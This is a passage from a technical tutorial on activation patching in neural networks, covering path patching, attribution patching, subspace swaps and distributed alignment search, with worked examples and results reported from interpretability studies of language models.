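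The residual stream accumulates each layer's output, so a single contribution at layer 9 can make swaps at layers 10, 11 and 12 succeed as well. Swapping the output of one attention or MLP layer narrows down where the information enters, but that output may be too small to have much effect. In their study of factual recall, Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared such joint swaps with the sum of the single-layer effects in GPT-2 XL. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint swap's peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum's. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak. A strong result for a window is therefore evidence about the whole window, not about its middle layer.

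One can also swap the components of an attention head separately. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can read, which determines how much attention each position gets. It then sums the value vectors from these positions, weighted by attention. Swapping only the queries tests whether the difference between the prompts affects where the head attends, and swapping only the values tests whether that difference affects what the head copies.

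A successful activation swap at a specific component does not show that the capability originates there. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a pretrained model with a version that further training had made better at following instructions. They kept the input fixed and copied the weights of single heads and neurons from the specialised model into the pretrained one. Combining this with activation swaps, they traced the instruction signal from components in shallow layers to heads in the middle layers, which gather it and pass it on. Swapping the activation of one of these middle heads can succeed because that activation already contains what the shallow layers computed.

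### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers often call the two prompts clean and corrupted. The model shows the behaviour of interest only on the clean one. Denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run, tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run, tests whether the site is necessary for it.

Heimersheim and Nanda show with two logic gates that these tests can disagree. Suppose that components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that a third component combines them. It could compute A AND B, A OR B, or simply their average:

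| Run | A, B | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clean, with B corrupted | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows are the same because both swaps create the same state. The tests differ only in what they compare it with. For AND, the output is 0, which matches the corrupted output but not the clean one, so restoring A seems to have no effect while corrupting B seems to destroy the behaviour. For OR, the output is 1, so restoring A seems to recover the behaviour while corrupting B seems to have no effect. The two tests agree only for the average, so running both helps to distinguish the three cases.

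A second example from Heimersheim and Nanda has two components in sequence. In an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but denoising the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean activation already includes the head's effect, so denoising can find a late component and miss the earlier components it depends on.

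For this reason, a set of components that is sufficient in a denoising test may be only a cross-section of the circuit. To test a complete circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest noising everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

The labels "clean" and "corrupted" are sometimes arbitrary. If both prompts are IOI sentences with different answers, the model performs the same task on both, and exchanging the labels turns every denoising swap into a noising swap. To test what the task itself requires, researchers need a prompt that does not pose the task, such as "John and Mary went to the store. Charlie gave a bottle of milk to", where no name occurs twice.

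### Choosing the source

A swap can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find components that process which leader the sentence is about. It will miss those that determine that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts. This is usually useful because it separates one computation from the many others the model performs at the same time.

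Small differences between prompts can affect which components respond. In the clean prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is Mary, the second name. Changing only the giver to Mary makes the answer John, the first name. Changing the giver to Mary and also reversing the opening names to "Mary and John" still makes the answer John, but keeps it in second place. A component that tracks only the answer's position would respond to the first change but not the second.

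Zhang and Nanda found such a dependence in GPT-2 small. When they corrupted the second mention of the giver, swaps missed most of the three name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. Almost every variant of the method found all three heads when they corrupted the two names at the start instead.

A random input changes nearly everything. This is useful for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete, because all its variables change. It is less useful for finding out what a component does, since the component could be responding to any of the differences. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming.

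Causal tracing adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, which avoids the need for a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice between noise and a second prompt matters by repeating the original experiment on factual recall with 145 pairs of prompts. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported. When they instead used a second prompt with a different subject, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower, the peak was hardly visible. Across different numbers of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a second prompt.

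Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the model's normal computation, and the IOI task gives some evidence for this. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name an average of 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave it 26% and the other name 21%. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers brought back the full logit difference (104%) under replacement, but only 49% under noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever a suitable prompt exists, though they do not conclude that the original result was an illusion. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak.

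### Swapping along one connection

An ordinary swap at a component A affects everything that reads A's output. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. Suppose that only component B should receive the source value. Write r for the vector that B reads from the residual stream on the base, and a_b and a_s for A's output on the base and the source. Since the residual stream is a sum, B's new input is

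r′ = r + (a_s − a_b)

The researcher computes B's output from r′, writes it into the base run and recomputes the later layers. Every other component that reads A's output directly still receives a_b.

Swapping the value carried by a single connection can distinguish networks that look alike when whole activations are swapped. For example, one network computes B = 2A and outputs B, while another computes B = A and outputs A + B. If A is 1 on the base input and 3 on the source input, swapping A raises the output from 2 to 6 in both networks, and swapping B also changes the output in both. Swapping A only along its direct connection to the output leaves the first network at 2, because it has no such connection, but raises the second to 3 + 1 = 4. A therefore affects the output only through B in the first network, but both directly and through B in the second.

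*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the technique into a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located. The technique's best-known application is Wang and colleagues' 2022 analysis of IOI in GPT-2 small. *The Same But Different* (2024) describes how researchers work backward from the output, patching through the important heads at each layer. In GPT-2 small, the name movers at the last token affect the output directly. Their attention depends on the S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject), which in turn use the output of heads that detect the repeated name.

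Swapping whole heads would have found only part of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda tried it on 500 prompts, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the names and scored effects by logit difference, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the three name movers and neither of the two heads that detect duplicates. All the heads they detected belonged to the published circuit.

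Algorithms can automate the search. The best known is ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It starts at the output, tests each incoming connection with a swap, removes those with little effect, and repeats this for the components that remain.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason for caution about treating the result as the model's mechanism for the task. They used a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as "A B C D" and later repeats "A B C", and the model has to produce "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data and added a control condition. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave them 75 circuits.

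Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. This probably reflects redundancy in the models, with ACDC keeping one of several equivalent sets of connections, rather than different ways of copying rare and common tokens. The connections specific to one band also helped in the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated runs within the same band also produced different circuits. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules. Their pipeline detected the difference in six models where separate tests had confirmed different components.

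The study also shows that a circuit's measured accuracy depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Accuracy could appear up to 85 percentage points higher if the researchers kept all outgoing connections of every selected component instead of only the connections ACDC had selected.

### Comparing swaps across many inputs

The swaps so far test an existing hypothesis, but an input swap graph can suggest a new one. The graph is built for a single component, and each node is an input. For every ordered pair of inputs, the researcher copies the component's activation on the first input into the run on the second and measures how much the output changes. Inputs that can exchange activations without changing the output much form clusters. If a property is constant within each cluster and differs between clusters, the component may represent that property.

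Suppose a network computes a + b + c and one component stores a + b. The inputs (1, 4, 2), (2, 3, 9) and (5, 0, 1) can swap this component's activation without changing the output, because a + b = 5 in each. They therefore form a cluster. In GPT-2 small, the graph for one of the name mover heads sorts IOI sentences almost perfectly by the name of the indirect object, which matches the role that path patching had suggested. The 2020 study of negation in BERT worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of inputs that fit it.

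Clusters can be misleading if the output contains too little information. If the network output only whether its final sum is even, inputs with a + b = 5 and a + b = 7 would be interchangeable too. A swap can also preserve the answer in one direction but not the other. In a network that multiplies a by b, replacing b doesn't change the answer when the base input has a = 0, but copying b from that input into another may. It therefore helps to compare whole output distributions and to use inputs on which the component always matters. The number of swapped passes grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 100 inputs require about 10,000 passes.

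### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Testing every small site separately can be impossible. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in the post of that name, estimates the effect of swapping each one, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

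Let F(h) be the output score when the site carries the activation h and the rest of the base run proceeds from there. The exact effect of the swap is F(h_s) − F(h_b). With Δ = h_s − h_b, a Taylor expansion around the base gives

F(h_s) − F(h_b) = ∇F(h_b) · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ + …

where ∇F is the gradient, which contains the slope of the score for each number in h, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

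estimated effect = ∇F(h_b) · (h_s − h_b)

One backward pass gives the gradient at every site, and the two forward passes give all the activation differences. Nanda estimates that, for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this is about 30,000 times as fast as running a separate swap for every head at every position.

The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the activation. It fails if the slope at the base is very different from the slope along the rest of the path to the source. Attention is a common example. When a single key changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the match between query and key. If s rises from −8 on the base to 2 on the source, the weight rises from almost 0 to 0.88. But the curve is nearly flat at −8, so the gradient gives an estimated rise of only 0.003. In the opposite direction, from 2 to −8, it gives an estimated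 fall of 1.05, fairly close to the true fall of 0.88. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps.

They also describe a failure that occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, and the component appears unimportant. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer.

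In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, the estimate worked well for attention heads and most layer outputs but badly for the full residual stream and the first MLP, where a swap changes a large part of the state. He considers missed components worse than false alarms, since researchers can check the highest-ranked candidates afterwards with real swaps.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the second-order term, either once or in five smaller steps from base to source:

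| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction usually improved the estimate, but a single step made it much worse for Pythia-410M, where the activations of the two inputs were too far apart. For factual recall, where the other input had a random token in one position, large errors remained in every model tested.

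One GPT-2 head that detects duplicated names had the seventh-largest true effect, but the gradient estimate was too small by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so someone who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the output score as that neuron's value changes, and found almost no correlation (0.04). Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded, so the estimate can be unreliable even for a component that looks almost linear by itself.

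### Later components that compensate

A real swap can also understate what a component does. In the IOI circuit, disabling a name mover causes backup heads in later layers to make up for part of the lost effect. If the name mover added X to the logit difference and the backups restore 0.7X, a noising test shows a loss of only 0.3X. Heimersheim and Nanda cite the 0.7 figure from *The Hydra Effect* and note that the remaining effect is usually still large enough to see.

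Nanda distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In parallel redundancy, several components do the same job all the time, and swapping one of them removes only that component's contribution. In serial redundancy, a later component becomes active only when an earlier one fails. Serial redundancy is harder to interpret because the swap changes what the later component does. Whether this happens may depend on the source input, since an activation from a similar prompt might be close enough to normal that the backup heads stay inactive.

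Some models probably learn backups because of dropout, which randomly disables connections during training and so makes it risky to rely on a single one. Nanda reports that newer models trained without dropout also seem to have redundancy, though less of it. He finds this puzzling and offers only a tentative explanation.

Path patching can reveal compensation by separating a component's direct effect on the output from its total effect. If the direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1, later components must have cancelled 2, so a component with a small total effect can still make a large contribution. Kramár and colleagues computed the ratio of direct to total effect for MLP components whose effects the gradient estimate had badly understated. The ratio was 5.35 and 12.2 in two of the three most serious cases, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect.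 To test a suspected backup, one can swap it together with the original component, just as one must corrupt both inputs of an OR gate to change its output.

### Swaps that exceed the total effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that swapping part of a layer in Pythia-410m could produce more than the total effect. The task was again to judge movie reviews. Swapping the full residual stream at the adjective and the verb produced 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, and the lower bounds of the confidence intervals were at least 104%. Pythia-410m was the only one of the seven models in this experiment to exceed 100%.

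To see how this can happen, write p for the activations at the swapped positions and q for those at all other positions of the layer. The partial swap gives the score F(p_s, q_b), and swapping the whole layer gives F(p_s, q_s), the source's own score. The difference between the partial effect G and the total effect T is

G − T = F(p_s, q_b) − F(p_s, q_s)

The partial swap's effect therefore exceeds the total effect exactly when also switching the other positions to the source would lower the score. In Pythia-410m, switching them would lower it by about 20% of T. Perhaps later tokens in the source run carry information, missing from the base run, that moderates the sentiment of the two words.

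GPT-2 small has negative name movers, attention heads that consistently lower the logit of the correct answer on the IOI task. A circuit that omits them can match or exceed the full model's logit difference with only some of the helpful heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because a score near 100% may come from two omissions that cancel.

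## Swapping only a subspace

In the two-digit network, neither single-neuron swap could exchange the digit a, even though the hidden layer determines a exactly. We can see why by writing the hidden layer as a sum with one vector for each digit:

h = (a + b, a − b) = a · (1, 1) + b · (1, −1)

Both vectors have a non-zero entry at each neuron, so no group of neurons contains all of a and none of b. The same problem arises in any network that stores several variables along directions that share neurons. A subspace swap avoids it by replacing only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions.

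The failure of neuron swaps can be easy to overlook. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe another network that computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden layer is the input vector rotated by 20°:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input should change the output to "true". Swapping h₁ instead gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Swapping h₁ fails only on this one of the 16 ordered pairs, so the IIA is 94% even though h₁ mixes the two inputs. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20° before the swap separates the inputs and raises the IIA to 100%.

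### The projection formula

Suppose that we want to exchange a k-dimensional subspace of an activation with n neurons. Let P be an n × k matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, so that PᵀP = I. The k numbers in Pᵀh are the coordinates of h within the subspace, and PPᵀh is the part of h that lies in it. The remainder, h − PPᵀh, is perpendicular to it. Taking the first part from the source and the remainder from the base gives

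Swap(h_b, h_s) = PPᵀh_s + (h_b − PPᵀh_b) = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

We can check this by multiplying the result by Pᵀ. Since PᵀP = I, the terms with h_b cancel and leave Pᵀh_s, so the coordinates inside the subspace have their source values. For any vector v perpendicular to the subspace, vᵀP = 0, so the component along v keeps its base value.

Swapping individual neurons and swapping the whole activation are special cases of swapping a subspace. If each column of P has a 1 at one neuron and 0 everywhere else, PPᵀ is a diagonal matrix that picks out those neurons. If k = n, then PPᵀ = I and the formula returns h_s.

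In the two-digit network, changing a moves the hidden layer along (1, 1), so we can try P = (1, 1)/√2. The activations from the earlier example, h_b = (3, −1) and h_s = (8, 2), differ by (5, 3). The projection replaces both entries of this difference by their average:

PPᵀ(5, 3) = ½ (5 + 3, 5 + 3) = (4, 4)

The new state is (3, −1) + (4, 4) = (7, 3), which gives the output 52, the target of the abstract swap. The digits (5, 2) have a sum of 7 and a difference of 3, so an ordinary input could also have produced this state. Swapping along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, gives the state (4, −2) and the output 13, which is the correct result for swapping b.

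This works for every pair of inputs because the vectors for a and b are perpendicular. If they weren't, projecting onto one would also capture part of the other, and swapping one without changing the other would require different directions for reading and writing.

### The same swap as a rotation

Geiger and colleagues define the operation differently. They rotate the activation, replace some of the rotated coordinates with their source values, and rotate back. Let R be an n × n orthogonal matrix, which means that RᵀR = I, and let its first k rows be Pᵀ. (An orthogonal matrix can also include a reflection, which makes no difference here.) Let M be a diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros. The three steps are then

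Rᵀ[M R h_s + (I − M) R h_b] = h_b + RᵀMR(h_s − h_b)

M keeps only the first k rows of R, so RᵀMR = PPᵀ and the two definitions agree. Conversely, the columns of any P can be the first k rows of such a matrix, since one can always add perpendicular unit vectors until there are n.

For the two-digit network, R has the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. It turns the base activation into √2 · (1, 2) and the source activation into √2 · (5, 3), which are the digits scaled by √2. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives √2 · (5, 2), and rotating back gives (7, 3).

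The projection takes less compute to train than a full rotation. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, a full rotation has about 16.8 million entries, while P has 32,768 for an eight-dimensional subspace. The individual columns of P have no meaning by themselves, because rotating them within the subspace leaves PPᵀ, and therefore the swap, unchanged.

### Ways to choose the subspace

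Nobody can read the right direction off a real network's weights as we did here, so P has to come from data. There are four common methods:

| Method | How it chooses P | Result in the two-digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | Subtracts the mean activation for one value of the variable from the mean for another | (1, 1) if b is unrelated to a |
| Linear probe | Uses the weights that best predict the variable from the activation | (1, 1) |
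| Principal components | Takes the directions along which activations vary most | Undetermined, since a and b vary equally |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Trains the directions until the swapped output matches the abstract swap | (1, 1) |

The small network shows how the first three methods can fail. Suppose we compare inputs where a is 5 to 9 with inputs where a is 0 to 4. If b is random, the difference of means is (5, 5), the right direction. If b happens to equal a in every example, the difference is (10, 0), which points along neuron 1. Principal component analysis has no information about which variable we want. If a ranged only from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 9, it would return (1, −1), the direction for b. A probe finds the right direction here, but only because the network reads a from the same direction that best predicts it, which the probe's training doesn't require.

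DAS avoids this by using the output. For a direction at a given angle from the diagonal, we can calculate the average squared error between the swapped output and its target over random pairs of digits. The error is 833 at 45° (the direction of neuron 1), 195 at 20°, 50 at 10° and 0 at the diagonal, so gradient descent leads to the correct direction.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore group these methods by what they are fitted to. A probe and DAS are both supervised, but the probe is fitted to activations and DAS to the effect of a swap. Fitting to effects has its own problem, since some training losses keep rewarding a larger effect even after it exceeds the effect of swapping the whole activation.

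A direction that predicts a variable can be useless for changing it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to predict whether a digit column received a carry in addition. At the last token of the prompt, the probes were 71% to 74% accurate, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Dalton then moved single activations along the probe's direction to the average position for the opposite carry. This made the answer with the opposite carry no more likely than equally large moves in random perpendicular directions did. The new value was a class average rather than a value from a source input, as it would be in a strict swap, but a swap along this direction would move the activation along the same line.

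Swapping a principal component is sometimes enough to change a model's output. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. They tried principal components first and trained DAS only where those had no causal effect. The top component at layer 13 worked for the second number. For the first number, which an attention head copies to the position of the second, they needed a DAS direction at the head's output. Swapping a single direction for either number changed the answer, even though the numbers' activations lie along a curve.

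### Training with distributed alignment search

DAS begins with a hypothesis, that is, a causal model C with a variable Z, and a site where the network might store Z. The training data are pairs of inputs, each with a counterfactual label y_abs, which is the output of the abstract swap on Z. For each batch of pairs, the loop is:

```
h_s   ← activation at the site in N(x_s)              # source pass
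p     ← N(x_b), with h ← h + P Pᵀ (h_s − h) there     # swapped pass
loss  ← average of −log p(y_abs)                      # cross-entropy
P     ← gradient step on the loss, keeping PᵀP = I
```

The optimiser changes only P and leaves the network's weights frozen, though gradients still pass backward through the network's later layers. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is low when the swapped network gives the counterfactual label a high probability. Training cannot maximise IIA directly, because IIA counts right and wrong answers and so has no useful gradient, but IIA is used to score the result after training.

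An ordinary gradient step would change the lengths of P's columns and the angles between them. With columns of length 2, PPᵀ would multiply the difference between the activations by 4, so training could reduce its loss by exaggerating a small difference. Geiger and colleagues prevent this with a parametrisation in which the optimiser adjusts unrestricted numbers and a fixed function turns them into an orthogonal matrix. One such function is R = exp(A − Aᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. Transposing the exponent reverses its sign, so RᵀR = I for any square matrix A.

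The labels have to match the variable that the network stores. When Hindupur and colleagues gave the model the numbers (3, 10) as the base and copied in activations from (60, 10), a successful swap made it answer 3, because the activations held the position of the larger number, not its value. If the label had been 60, every such success would have counted as a failure.

Researchers also have to choose which kind of input is the source and which is the base. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), which looks for a subspace that distinguishes metaphorical from literal sentences, alternates these roles during training, so the subspace has to work for swaps both ways. On even steps, the source is literal and the base is metaphorical, and on odd steps the roles are reversed. When C has several variables, DAS can train one rotation for all of them and assign each a separate block of coordinates, which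 keeps their subspaces perpendicular. In the original DAS experiments, some training examples swapped one variable and others swapped two at once, each from its own source.

The basic form of DAS does not choose the layer, the token position or k, so researchers usually train a separate subspace for each candidate and compare the results. This search takes a lot of compute. A larger k can capture more of the variable, but the swap then also transfers more of the other information in the activation. At k = n, it replaces the whole activation and isolates nothing. One direction may be enough for a yes-or-no variable, but representing the months of the year may take several.

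### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, each represented by a random vector. The answer is "true" if w and x are equal and so are y and z, or if neither pair is equal. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. A three-layer network learned the task perfectly, even with new vectors.

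The natural algorithm computes w = x and y = z and then compares the results. The study tested whether the first layer held these two variables, and compared this hypothesis with two others. For each, it also tried groups of neighbouring neurons, and the neurons closest to the directions that DAS had found:

| Hypothesised variables | DAS | Best group of neurons | Neurons closest to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
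| w = x and y = z | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Only w = x | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| The identity of w | 52% | 50% | 46% |

These IIA scores come from the training pairs, and the DAS scores are the best across several subspace sizes and three runs. Overfitting is still unlikely to explain them, because a rotation of the smaller network's 16 neurons has only 256 entries and the training set had 640,000 pairs. At the second layer, the IIA for the two equalities fell to at most 67%, presumably because the network had already begun to combine them.

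A subspace could reach a perfect IIA by containing either the relation (whether w and x are equal) or the objects themselves, because swapping both objects also swaps whether they are equal. To distinguish these cases, the researchers fixed the trained subspace and trained a second rotation inside it to swap only the identity of w. Its IIA was at most 51%, so the subspace seems to contain the relation and not the objects.

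In a second experiment, the same test gave the opposite result. It used a BERT model trained on the task from the 2020 study of negation, where the relation between two words determines whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace at layer 9 where swaps exchanged the word relation with an IIA of 100%. But after a second rotation inside that subspace, swaps could exchange the identity of a single word with an IIA of 98%, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

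### Results on language models

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues compares DAS with other methods on several models. One task uses four-way multiple-choice questions about colours, with the hypothesis that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. To separate the two steps, some source prompts use different letters from the base. Suppose the base has choices A, B, C and D, with D correct, and the source has Q, R, S and T, with R correct. Swapping the position should give B, the second letter of the base, while swapping the answer letter should give R.

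The table shows the IIA in percent for some of the variables, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A trained mask selects the neurons and the principal components.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer (colours) | Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the answer (colours) | Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 46 (68) |
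| Position of the answer (school science) | Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | Llama-3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | Gemma-2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (57) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 35 (45) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

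DAS has the highest average in every row except the last. Its lead is often smaller at the best layer, where it is only one or two points on the science questions. For the answer letter itself, a whole-activation swap at the best layer scored 100% in both models, so a trained subspace cannot improve on that. DAS is most useful when an activation contains several variables and only one of them should change, as with the attributes of a city. Mueller and colleagues note that the comparison favours DAS because it is the only method compared that uses the hypothesised algorithm to build its directions.

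Some later results are much higher. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and trained subspaces for the starting month, the number of months added and the answer. If the base is "two months after April" and the source is "six months after October", swapping in the source's starting month should give December, two months after October. They tried every layer at the last token, with subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary sums. The largest subspace usually did best.

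In all the cyclic tasks, the IIA just before the MLP of layer 18 was above 95% for both the starting point and the number added. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while the IIA for the answer's subspace reached 100%. This suggests that the model combines the two inputs there. The IIA scores alone aren't enough to tell how, because the targets would be the same whether the model stepped around a circle of months or added numbers and converted the sum.

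Feucht and colleagues also swapped between tasks. They combined the subspaces trained on sums and on months, then copied the activations in the combined subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, more than 60% of these swaps gave the expected number, and none produced a month. The model apparently first adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a month. The cross-task swaps are stronger evidence than the original IIA because DAS had never trained on pairs from different tasks.

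### Rival hypotheses with high scores

DAS can also give high scores to several explanations of the same behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies passages that use "they" for a technician and "she" for a customer, then leave out the pronoun in a sentence about the technician. A model might fill the gap with the pronoun bound to the technician, the most recent pronoun, or the stereotypical pronoun for the occupation. The researchers trained a subspace for each mechanism.

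On a mixed set of passages, the best layer of Gemma-2-9B had an IIA of 100% for both binding and recency. But two mechanisms often predict the same pronoun, in which case a swap of either would count as a success for both. The researchers therefore built three datasets, each designed to isolate one mechanism. Training on these gave an IIA of only 52% to 60% for binding.

They then froze the rotations and evaluated each one on all three datasets. Gemma's recency rotation scored 99% on the dataset that isolates recency and at most 12% on the other two, so it seems to be a distinct subspace. Across the models, the rotations for binding and stereotypes tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. The researchers conclude that these two largely overlap, which could not have been detected from their separate IIA scores.

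### The search for a carry

Carries in addition are a good test for DAS because the algorithm is well known and we can calculate the right value. Dalton trained carry subspaces in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after the reinforcement learning that followed it. Each version wrote out its working on four-digit sums. In each pair of base and source sums, swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the base's answer. For example, the base might be 2153 + 4324 = 6477, and the source might end in 8 + 9, which also gives a final digit of 7 but carries 1 into the next column. Swapping in the source's carry should change the base's answer to 6487.

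The study used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for choosing the layer, position and run, and 64 for the final test. It used a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. Both subspaces took up slightly more than half of the 4,096 dimensions. In the final test, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) with the earlier version of the model and eight pairs (12.5%) with the later one.

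The scores on the 256 selection pairs were already only 3.1% and 9.4%, so there was no large drop between the two sets of pairs that would have pointed to overfitting in the selection. Copying the whole layer-27 activations of the eight tokens before the relevant column, without DAS, never produced the predicted answer either. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over several tokens or stored nonlinearly, but doesn't rule out that the swaps were in the wrong place, that the optimisation failed, or that the hypothesised carry was the wrong variable.

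The carry scores in the MIB table are also weak. Mueller and colleagues report that Gemma's are at chance and suggest that neither model may have a carry variable. Results from Feucht and colleagues make this more plausible for Llama. In the same model, they isolated the numbers being added and the full sum almost perfectly, and the neurons they identified compute the sum through periodic features, such as its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. A model that adds this way might never represent a carry separately, in which case a low IIA is the correct result.

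### Held-out pairs

A trained subspace can overfit its training pairs. Even an eight-dimensional subspace can have tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, while some studies train on a few hundred examples. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used about 160 to 240 in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. With so few examples, training may find directions that give the right labels for these pairs without isolating the variable. A held-out test checks for this, because such directions should fail on new pairs.

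Choosing the best layer, k and random seed can also inflate a score. Suppose 100 subspaces are all worthless, each with a 50% chance of success on every pair. On 50 pairs, the best of them will score about 68% on average by luck. Researchers therefore need one set of pairs for choosing the subspace and another, used only once, for measuring the reported IIA. The colour questions in MIB come with 110 training examples, 50 for validation and 50 in each of two test sets (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). With test sets this small, differences of a few points between methods mean little.

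The easiest held-out pairs are new combinations of familiar words. MIB's private test set for indirect object identification is harder because its names and objects do not occur in the training data, so directions tied to particular names should fail there. Swaps between tasks are harder still. Steele and colleagues used sentences like "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." and trained a subspace that controls which colour the model reports. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs or the past, also controlled the model's answers for the other kinds well above a random baseline, in three families of models.

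Despite all this, swapping a subspace could still change the output through a route that the network does not normally use, and it may do so on every held-out pair as well.

### Random subspaces of equal rank

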